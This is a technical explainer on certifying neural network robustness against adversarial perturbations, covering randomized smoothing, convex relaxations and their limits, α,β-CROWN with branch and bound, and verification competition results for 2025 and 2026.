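Sampling can support a guarantee if it estimates an average instead of a maximum. Randomized smoothing does this for a modified classifier. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If noisy copies of x0 get class c with probability p > 1/2, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

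σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A program estimates p from samples and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. With a 99.9% limit, the procedure returns an invalid radius at most once in a thousand runs.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. It replaces the margin with σ·Φ⁻¹(p), whose ℓ2 slope is provably at most 1 for any network, so only this margin has to be estimated. CLEVER computes the margin exactly but has to estimate the largest slope. The error in an estimated probability can be bounded for any network, but the error in an estimate of the largest slope cannot, because a steep region can be arbitrarily small.

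Random noise works well even for Example B. With σ = 4, the mean m has a standard deviation of 4/28, or about 0.14, and the network keeps its prediction for 99.0% of noisy inputs. From 100,000 samples, the lower confidence limit is typically about 98.9%, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 9.2, close to the true distance of 28/3, or about 9.3. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size r has an ℓ2 size of at most 28r, so this also certifies an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.328, just below the true distance of 0.333.

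The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. In Example B, the smoothed and original classifiers have the same decision boundary because the boundary is flat, but in general they differ. Each prediction requires many runs of the network, which usually has to be trained on noisy inputs to remain accurate. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

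Another use of sampling is to estimate how much of the ball is adversarial. If none of 512,000 random points changes the prediction, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6 in a million points do. Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar (2019) estimate much smaller failure probabilities with multilevel splitting, which works as follows:

1. Draw random points and keep those with the lowest margins, for example one in ten.
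2. Copy these points and move the copies randomly, without letting their margins rise above the level just reached.
3. Again keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and repeat until the margin falls below zero.
4. Multiply the shares kept at each level to get the failure probability.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻²⁰ then takes about 20 levels instead of more than 10²⁰ samples. For a finite number of points, the method doesn't give an exact confidence limit for its estimate, as simple sampling does.

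A small failure probability doesn't imply a large r0. In Example B, fewer than 2 in 10¹⁹ points of the ball with R = 1 are adversarial, so random sensor noise would practically never cause an error. An attack would still succeed at the first attempt, with a perturbation of size just over 1/3. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents robustness with high probability as a compromise between average-case and worst-case robustness, because training against the worst case can be too conservative. Any such probability depends on how the perturbations are distributed, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for when this distribution is unknown.

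Linear relaxation can also bound a failure probability without sampling. PROVEN, a 2019 method from Weng's group, combines the linear bound on the margin with the distribution of the perturbations. For Example B and ε = 0.4, the bound is g ≥ 0.25 − 2.375m, so the margin can only be negative if m is above 0.105. If each input changes by an independent random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is below 2 × 10⁻¹². The network is not robust at this radius, but such random perturbations almost never change its prediction.

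## Why do certified bounds fall short of the true distance?

A certified bound must account for every value its relaxation allows, including many that the network never produces. Some of this slack comes from the straight lines used to bound each unstable neuron's output. The rest comes when a method adds up worst cases that no single input causes together.

### How the error builds up

Overestimating the range of a neuron's input moves the upper line further from the ReLU and can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose a neuron's input really lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the ReLU changes nothing and adds no error. If the computed range is too wide by 1 at each end, it runs from −0.5 to 3.5, and the program has to use an upper line that is 0.375 too high at an input of 0.5.

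This happens in Singh and colleagues' small network, where s is never negative but Fast-Lin's lower limit for it is −1. It can happen again in every later layer, because each layer's ranges depend on the lines used in earlier layers, and the weights can magnify the errors.

Fast methods keep only one lower line per neuron. This loosens the bound a little more because the line that fits a neuron best may not give the tightest final bound, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) also notes.

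### The triangle relaxation

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) proposed the triangle relaxation, which keeps both lower lines of an unstable ReLU and the upper line. Wong and Kolter later used the same constraints. Ehlers gets initial values of l and u from interval arithmetic, then solves two linear programmes per neuron to find its smallest and largest possible values. The narrower ranges give smaller triangles, so repeating the process can tighten the ranges again.

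A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation based only on one neuron's z and h can be tighter. Even so, the triangle relaxation certifies a radius of only 1.0 for Example A, where r0 is 1.5.

At the input (ε, 0), each neuron outputs ε, but its triangle also allows 1.5ε. No input in the square makes the two outputs add up to 3ε, because they always satisfy

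h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε,

while the two triangles together only give h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε. Adding the joint constraint gives the exact minimum margin, 3 − 2ε. Liu and colleagues give the same general reason for the triangle's looseness, which is that it drops the dependencies between neurons in a layer.

The limit of 1.0 assumes that l and u are valid for the whole ball. When Ehlers tightens the ranges, he also uses the condition the solver tries to satisfy, here g ≤ 0. For ε = 1.2, this condition requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 3, while the upper lines give h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2.4. So x₁ must be at least 0.6, which raises the lower limit of z₁ and z₂ from −2.4 to −0.6. With the new lines, h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.6x₁ + 0.96, which is at most 2.88. This is less than 3, so no input in the ball can meet the condition, and the network is robust at 1.2. In this example, repeating the step enough times certifies any radius below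 1.5.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much of the gap remains after solving the triangle relaxation exactly. Their framework covers methods that replace each activation function separately with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. These include Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method. They call the best bound that any such method can reach the "convex relaxation barrier".

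Duality doesn't avoid the barrier, even when the dual problem is formed directly from the original network without first relaxing its activation functions. Salman and colleagues proved that, for common activations such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the best bound from this dual equals the best bound from the relaxation.

To reach the barrier in practice, they worked through each network layer by layer, solving two linear programmes per hidden neuron to find its tightest range, and then one for each rival class. They estimate that checking ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 100,000 programmes, or about 11 days of computation at ten seconds each. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines.

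The networks were fully connected and convolutional ReLU classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues used ordinary training, training on adversarial examples, or Wong and Kolter's certified training, which includes the proven bound in the training objective. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii over ten MNIST images. The fast bound is Wong and Kolter's, and the attack is PGD, a multi-step gradient attack.

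| Network | Training | Fast bound | Best relaxation | Attack | Best relaxation as a share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | Ordinary | 0.0142 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 56% |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | Adversarial | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 54% |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | Certified | 0.0815 | 0.0853 | 0.1181 | 72% |
| 9 hidden layers of 100 | Ordinary | 0.0114 | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 45% |
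| 9 hidden layers of 100 | Adversarial | 0.0194 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 27% |
| 9 hidden layers of 100 | Certified | 0.0683 | 0.0740 | 0.1039 | 71% |
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 36% |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 55% |
| Small convolutional | Certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 71% |

Across all the trained networks, solving the relaxation exactly raised the average certified radius by 5% to 43%. In the worst case, the attack distance was still about five times the certified radius. Greater depth widened the gap for networks with ordinary or adversarial training but hardly affected it for those with certified training.

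Part of the gap may come from the attack, because the distance it finds is only an upper bound on r0. Salman and colleagues therefore also ran an exact solver, with a one-hour limit, on the network with two hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that each method proved robust.

| Training | ε | Fast bound | Best relaxation | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 |
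| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 |

For the adversarially trained network, the solver proved robustness for 65.6% of images and the best relaxation for 38.4%. The network is therefore robust on at least 27% of images that no method in the framework can certify. The true share could be higher, because the solver ran out of time on some images. With certified training, the solver finished on every image, and the best relaxation missed less than 3%.

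The barrier does not apply to exact verifiers, branch and bound or Lipschitz bounds, which is why the exact Lipschitz constant could certify 1.5 in Example A. Semidefinite relaxations can capture interactions between neurons in the same layer, but they are sometimes looser than the triangle relaxation, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

It is even possible to pass the barrier by bounding one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this with a tighter relaxation for each neuron. The triangle reduces a neuron's inputs to their weighted sum z, but a relaxation can also use the separate inputs. For any input in the square of Example A,

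ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₂ + ε and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ε − x₂.

These bounds add up to 2ε, which gives the exact radius of 1.5. In experiments on larger networks, a fast algorithm based on the tighter relaxation verified more inputs than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

The tightness of a bound depends on how the network computes a function, as well as on the function itself. Suppose a network should return x for inputs between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything larger. Two ways to compute this are

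ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

If x lies between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 2 for the first formula and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise linear functions have at least one network with exact bounds on every box. For functions of one input, the answer depends on the relaxation:

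- Interval arithmetic can be exact for any function that only rises or only falls. It cannot be exact for |x|, however the network computes it. This follows from a theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) about functions that are not invertible.
- DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex functions, including |x|.
- A relaxation that covers several neurons jointly can be exact for every piecewise linear function.

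The triangle relaxation is loose even for max(x₁, x₂), which has only two inputs. A simple network computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation's upper line bounds the output by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, but the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max avoids this problem. They consider a region around a point where x₁ = x₂, small enough that every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on that diagonal. There, they can reduce any network for max to the obvious one without loosening the triangle bound. The bound for the obvious network isn't exact, so the bound for the original network can't be either. Yet the function's maximum over the box is trivial to find without a relaxation. The function never decreases in either input, so it reaches its maximum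 at the corner where both inputs are largest.

These theorems concern exact bounds, but interval bounds can come arbitrarily close. An earlier result, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's exact bounds on every box in the region. The result doesn't show that training would find such a network.

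Covering more neurons jointly does not remove the barrier altogether. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with inputs between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). A convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f is 0. No input produces this midpoint, because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of f is 1, but a relaxation that works layer by layer can't prove a lower bound above 0, even if it covers all the neurons in each layer jointly. Increasing the output weights can make this gap arbitrarily large.

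A relaxation could also cover several layers jointly. Mao and colleagues show that if it covers any fixed share of the layers below 100%, its error can still be arbitrarily large on some networks. They call this the universal convex barrier. Their proof separates the two parts of the network with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. Because it uses specially built networks, it doesn't show how loose joint relaxations are on trained ones.

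Joint relaxations still have an advantage over the triangle relaxation. Every continuous piecewise linear function, including max, can be written as a network for which a joint relaxation is exact. The general construction adds neurons that limit the output to its exact range, so it requires knowing that range in advance and is not a practical way to verify a network.

### Why ℓ2 bounds can be much looser

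Some verifiers accept only a separate range for each input, so they have to enclose an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in a cube that extends ε from the centre along each axis. The corners of this cube are √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR image, √d is about 55. If the margin is linear with equal weights on all inputs, the certified radius is about 55 times too small. In Example A, which has two inputs, enclosing the ℓ2 ball in a square lowers the linear-relaxation radius only from 1.24 to 1.0.

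Applying the dual norm at the input avoids the cube there, but the hidden layers have a similar problem. As Salman and colleagues note, the triangle relaxation uses a separate range for every neuron, so the ranges of a layer form a box. Consider a network with 784 inputs and the margin

g(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₇₈₄))/28,

with the original input at zero. Each neuron can receive an input of ε within the ℓ2 ball, but only if all the others receive zero. When all inputs are equal, none can exceed ε/28. The table compares the certified radii:

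| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Linear relaxation, ball enclosed in a cube | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Linear relaxation with the dual norm | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| True distance | 0.036 | 1 |

In ℓ∞, every method is exact because all inputs can reach ε together. In ℓ2, even linear relaxation with the dual norm gives a bound that is too small by a factor of 14.5. The upper line for each neuron is x/2 + ε/2, and the 784 ε/2 terms add up as if every neuron could cover its full range at once. Solving the linear programme exactly doesn't help here, because only the upper lines enter the bound.

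### Why training changes the gap

Ordinary training reduces error on the training images but does nothing to keep a verifier's ranges narrow. In certified training, the loss depends on those ranges, so gradient descent can lower it by shrinking weights or by moving neurons' inputs away from zero, where the neurons would be unstable. The bound then becomes tighter as the network becomes more robust.

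Untrained networks also have large gaps. For MNIST networks with random weights, the best relaxation certified between 22% and 42% of the attack distance. The range was 20% to 56% after ordinary training and 67% to 78% after certified training.

On CIFAR-10, the effect was less consistent. For the small convolutional network, the share was 42% with ordinary training, 73% with adversarial training and 50% with certified training. Certified training still gave this network the largest average certified radius, 0.078 compared with 0.028 for adversarial training. Each average covers only ten images, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

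Training a network to have tight bounds can also make it less accurate. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, the MNIST network with two hidden layers misclassified 2.05% of unaltered test images after ordinary training. After certified training, it misclassified 4.09% with a training radius of 0.1 and 39.22% with a radius of 0.3.

According to Baader and colleagues, training with interval arithmetic consistently gives better results than training with tighter relaxations. They cite a 2022 paper by Jovanović and colleagues, which attributes this to optimisation. A bound used for training has to change continuously with the weights and must not be too sensitive to them, and of the relaxations studied, only interval arithmetic met both conditions.

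## How can certified bounds be tightened, and how large a network can be verified?

A verifier can tighten a linear relaxation by choosing better lines, adding constraints that link several neurons, or splitting the problem into cases. Splitting eventually gives the exact answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. In a 2025 competition, the leading verifier settled every question about one network with 138 million parameters, but left undecided more than a third of the questions about two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters.

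### Optimising the slopes

CROWN sets each lower slope α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, but every slope in between is also valid, and so is the final bound for any combination of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as adjustable numbers and search for the combination that gives the highest bound. Their method, α-CROWN, works as follows:

1. Compute the lower bound on the margin with some initial slopes.
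2. Use backpropagation to find how the bound changes with each slope.
3. Move every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and return any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end.
4. Repeat, and keep the highest bound.

The search may not find the best slopes, but every bound it computes is proven, so a program can stop the search at any time.

The network of Singh and colleagues shows the effect. On the square with ε = 1, CROWN's rule could not certify that y₁ exceeds y₂. Let both neurons in the first layer have slope α, and let the neuron with input s have slope γ. Then

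y₁ − y₂ = 1 + ReLU(s) ≥ 1 + 2αγx₁ ≥ 1 − 2αγ.

CROWN's slopes are α = γ = 1, which give a bound of −1. The derivative of the bound with respect to each slope is −2 there, so a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 lowers both slopes to 0.8 and raises the bound to −0.28. A second step lowers them to 0.64 and raises the bound to 0.18, which certifies the square. Further steps bring the bound closer to the true minimum of 1.

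If the pre-activation bounds l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same result as solving the linear programme. But α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the programme, because the slopes in early layers affect l and u in later layers. In the example, the lower limit of s rises from −2 towards 0 as α falls, which brings its upper line closer to the ReLU. A linear programme has to treat l and u as constants, because making them variables would make its constraints nonlinear. Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor is still 10 to 100 times faster than solving the programme.

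α-CROWN can't pass the convex relaxation barrier for an unsplit ball, because Salman and colleagues had already found the tightest range for every neuron. It also can't improve the radius of 1.0 in Example A, because the bound there uses only the upper lines.

### Constraints on several neurons

Joint constraints can certify more in Example A. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the two outputs add up to

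h₁ + h₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2 = x₁ + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2.

Separate ranges allow both |z₁| and |z₂| to reach 2ε, so the last term could be as large as 2ε. But |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the last term is at most ε. This gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε, the joint constraint that certifies the exact radius of 1.5.

PRIMA (Müller et al., 2021) finds such constraints automatically. It takes a small group of neurons from one layer and bounds combinations of their inputs, such as z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. From these bounds it computes a convex region that contains all the inputs and outputs the group can have together. In Example A, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ both lie between −2ε and 2ε, which is enough to derive the constraint above.

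The groups have to be small because k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ activation patterns. A program also can't use every group, since even a layer with 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three.

### Tighter bounds for ℓ2 balls

The same rewriting explains why linear relaxation did so badly in ℓ2 on the network with 784 inputs and the margin

g(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₇₈₄))/28.

The sum of the ReLUs is half the sum of the inputs plus half the sum of their absolute values. If each input is bounded separately, every input can have size ε, so the second part could be 392ε. But in an ℓ2 ball the absolute values add up to at most √784·ε = 28ε, so each part is at most 14ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − ε, which gives the exact radius of 1, compared with 0.069 from ordinary linear relaxation.

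Semidefinite relaxations capture such links, but solving them becomes very expensive as layers grow. SDP-CROWN, a method from 2025, uses the same mathematics to obtain a linear bound that CROWN can substitute back as usual. Suppose the inputs v of a layer lie within ℓ2 distance ρ of a centre v₀. The method adds

(λ/2)(‖v − v₀‖² − ρ²), with λ > 0,

to the quantity it wants to minimise. Inside the ball this term is never positive, so the new minimum is still a lower bound. The squared length is a sum over neurons, which leaves one small quadratic problem per neuron, each with a simple formula for its minimum. The program only has to optimise one extra number, λ, for each layer, along with the slopes.

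For the 784 neurons, the method reduces the constant term in the upper bound on the sum from 392ε to 14ε, a factor of 28, or √784. It helps less for ℓ∞ balls, where all the inputs can reach their limits at once.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound is the usual way to turn a fast but incomplete method into a complete one. If the lower bound for the whole ball is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. It then computes a bound for each case, discards the cases with positive bounds and splits the others again. The process ends when no cases are left or when the verifier finds an adversarial example.

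In Example A, the bound for the whole ball is 3 − 3ε. The search starts with z₁:

- If z₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, so g = 3 − ReLU(z₂). The upper line for the second neuron gives g ≥ 3 − ε − z₂/2 ≥ 3 − 2ε. This case is certified up to 1.5 at once.
- If z₁ is positive, the first neuron outputs z₁. The upper line for the second neuron now gives g ≥ 3 − ε − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ 3 − 3ε. This is no better than before, so the verifier also has to split on z₂.
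- If z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, g = 3 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3 − 2ε.
- If both are positive, g = 3 − 2x₁ ≥ 3 − 2ε.

Three final cases cover the whole ball, and the margin is positive in all of them for every ε below 1.5. The search therefore recovers r0 = 1.5 without dividing the case where z₁ is negative into its two activation patterns.

A verifier that runs out of time before finishing its search can still report a better bound than it started with, because the lowest bound among the current cases is a valid lower bound for the whole ball.

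### Split constraints as multipliers

In Example A, each bound reaches its minimum at an input that belongs to the case in question. This isn't always so. Suppose we split on z₁ in the network of Singh and colleagues and want a lower bound on s = h₁ + h₂ in the case where z₁ is positive. The first neuron then outputs z₁, and with slope 0 for the second neuron,

s ≥ z₁ = x₁ + x₂.

Minimising this over the whole square gives −2, although the case only contains inputs with z₁ ≥ 0. A linear programme can include this condition as a constraint, but solving one for every case is slow.

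Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the condition into the linear bound instead. For any number β ≥ 0, the product βz₁ is never negative in this case, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

s ≥ z₁ − βz₁ = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 1, the bound is 0, the true minimum. If the case requires a neuron to be negative, the method adds βz instead. Each split has its own multiplier β, and the program optimises all of them together with the slopes α. α,β-CROWN is based on this combination.

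The multipliers also detect cases that contain no inputs at all. Xu and colleagues proved that without such a check, branch and bound with linear bounds is not complete. It can split every neuron and still leave a case undecided because the required signs contradict each other. For example, no input satisfies both x − 1 ≥ 0 and x < 0. If both conditions have the multiplier β, they change a linear bound ax + k to

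ax + k − β(x − 1) + βx = ax + k + β.

The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the program can discard the case. Xu and colleagues' original program used a linear programming solver for this check, but only when the fast bounds stopped improving or too many cases had built up.

Linear bounds suit graphics processors well. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how β-CROWN evaluates thousands of cases in a single batch of matrix multiplications. Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of this kind of parallel search before the multipliers were available. Each task was to prove, within one hour, that a CIFAR-10 network wouldn't predict one particular wrong class for any input in an ℓ∞ ball.

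| Method | Hard tasks, base network: time | Cases | Timed out | Deep network: time | Cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, simple choice of neurons | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 35.2% | 2,855 s | 365 | 54.0% |
| Linear programming, learned choice of neurons | 1,255 s | 968 | 15.6% | 1,846 s | 196 | 18.4% |
| Lagrangian decomposition on a graphics processor | 628 s | 91,880 | 13.4% | 230 s | 6,721 | 4.4% |
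| α-CROWN with branch and bound | 634 s | 96,755 | 13.0% | 82 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

On the hard tasks, the simple linear programming method took about 1.6 seconds per case, while α-CROWN processed about 150 cases per second. α-CROWN needed many more cases because its bounds ignored the split constraints, but it processed each one so quickly that it still finished sooner.

Wang and colleagues report that, with the multipliers added, the search ran up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programming on CIFAR-10 networks. When stopped early, it also proved more images robust than a semidefinite method did, in about a thousandth of the time.

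### How many cases are there?

In the worst case, k unstable neurons produce 2ᵏ cases. At 150 cases per second, checking all the cases for 30 unstable neurons could take almost three months. A program that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more neurons in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branch and bound is practical only when a few splits settle most cases.

The order of the splits therefore matters a lot. BaBSR, a common rule, uses the pre-activation bounds to estimate how much splitting each neuron would raise the lower bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching computes actual bounds for the best few BaBSR candidates and picks the one with the largest improvement.

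A graph neural network can also learn which neurons to split. On the easy tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where no compared method timed out, the learned choice reduced the average number of cases from 585 to 269 and the time from 523 to 207 seconds. For curved activations, GenBaB has its own method of choosing which neurons to split.

A verifier can also split the input ball instead of the neurons. The linear bounds get tighter as the parts shrink, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. Input splitting works well for controllers with a few inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 parts, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image would give 2³⁰⁷².

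### Learning from settled cases

A settled case can help with the others. To see how, let p be 1 if a neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. An unstable neuron's output then satisfies

h ≤ u·p and h ≤ z − l(1 − p).

If p can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints reduce to the upper line of the triangle relaxation.

Suppose the verifier first examines the case in Example A where both neurons are active. There g = 3 − 2x₁, which is positive for every ε below 1.5, so an adversarial example can have at most one active neuron. We can write this as

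p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

Since u = 2ε, the outputs satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε(p₁ + p₂) ≤ 2ε, so g ≥ 3 − 2ε. This single bound covers the other three activation patterns. The new constraint is false for some inputs in the ball, such as (ε, 0), where both neurons are active, but it is safe to use because the verifier has already proved the margin positive for those inputs.

Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, because it cuts off part of the relaxed region without removing any possible adversarial example. GCP-CROWN (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each cutting plane its own multiplier, so that linear bound propagation can use it without a solver. The cutting planes themselves come from a mixed-integer programming solver, which produces them during its search. BICCOS (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) derives cutting planes from cases that branch and bound has already settled, as in the example. It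 also tries to leave out splits that the proof didn't need, because a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more cases.

### Clipping the domain

Even a failed bound can rule out part of a case. Take the case with z₁ positive in Example A, with ε = 1.25. The bound from before is

g ≥ 1.75 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,

which falls to −0.75 at (1.25, 1.25). An adversarial example would need 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1.75. Since neither input can exceed 1.25, this requires x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ ≥ −0.25. The verifier can ignore the rest of the square, which narrows the range of z₂ from between −2.5 and 2.5 to between −0.5 and 1.5. The new upper line for the second neuron gives

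g ≥ 2.625 − 1.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ ≥ 0.125.

This certifies the case without a split on z₂.

Ehlers tightened ranges in a similar way with linear programmes. Clip-and-Verify, which the developers of α,β-CROWN added in 2025, tightens them with fast linear bounds and works with splits on both inputs and neurons. The developers report, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time when proving the stability of neural network controllers. The competition's benchmark for this task has only 275 parameters and 6 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of its instances in 2025.

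### The verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a claim and a time limit. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for an undecided instance, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and the others were scaled accordingly. Teams could choose among rented machines of similar cost, including one with a 24 GB graphics card.

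Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, although one withdrew during the evaluation. It had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The organisers presented the 2026 results in July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools from eleven teams, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones.

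| Tool | Place in 2025 | Score in 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 740.3 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 593.3 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | | 2 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines several of the methods above, including optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Another new entry, SuperSimple, runs only CROWN, α-CROWN and an attack, without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, though some of these entered only part of the competition.

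Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are becoming more alike and that most combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The table below gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 benchmarks. "Violated" counts the instances for which it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
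| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ReLUSplitter, modified networks | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 151 | 20 | 49 |
| CORA, fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
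| VGG16, ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances. Of the 124 it left undecided, 96 came from the residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. NNV reported more proofs than α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, but counterexamples contradict some of them.

When Katz and colleagues studied the ACAS Xu aircraft networks in 2017, some instances took days to solve. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of about two minutes each. The limit for the residual networks and vision transformers was 100 seconds. In 2026, the time available for each benchmark averaged between 20 seconds and one hour per instance, and a tool could spend at most 147.5 hours on the full set of 3,618 instances.

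These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the benchmark designers removed the CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN could certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images whose classification a strong attack could change. α,β-CROWN verified 62.5% of the remaining 200 instances, which use an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Both transformers have two or three layers and were trained to be robust, and they classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

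### Does size determine difficulty?

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance but left more than a third of the vision transformer instances undecided, although the transformers have roughly 1/2,000 as many parameters. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons are unstable in the ball, how the network was trained and how large the perturbation is. Some VGG16 instances allow changes to only a single pixel, so few neurons may change state. All 21 instances for image generators with up to 68 million parameters were also solved, but those claims concern just five inputs.

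ReLUSplitter shows directly that unstable neurons matter. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function, which makes the proof harder even though the true distance to the nearest adversarial example doesn't change.

Verifiers can still handle some networks designed to be difficult. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, using a construction inspired by the NP-completeness proof of Katz and colleagues. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 instances.

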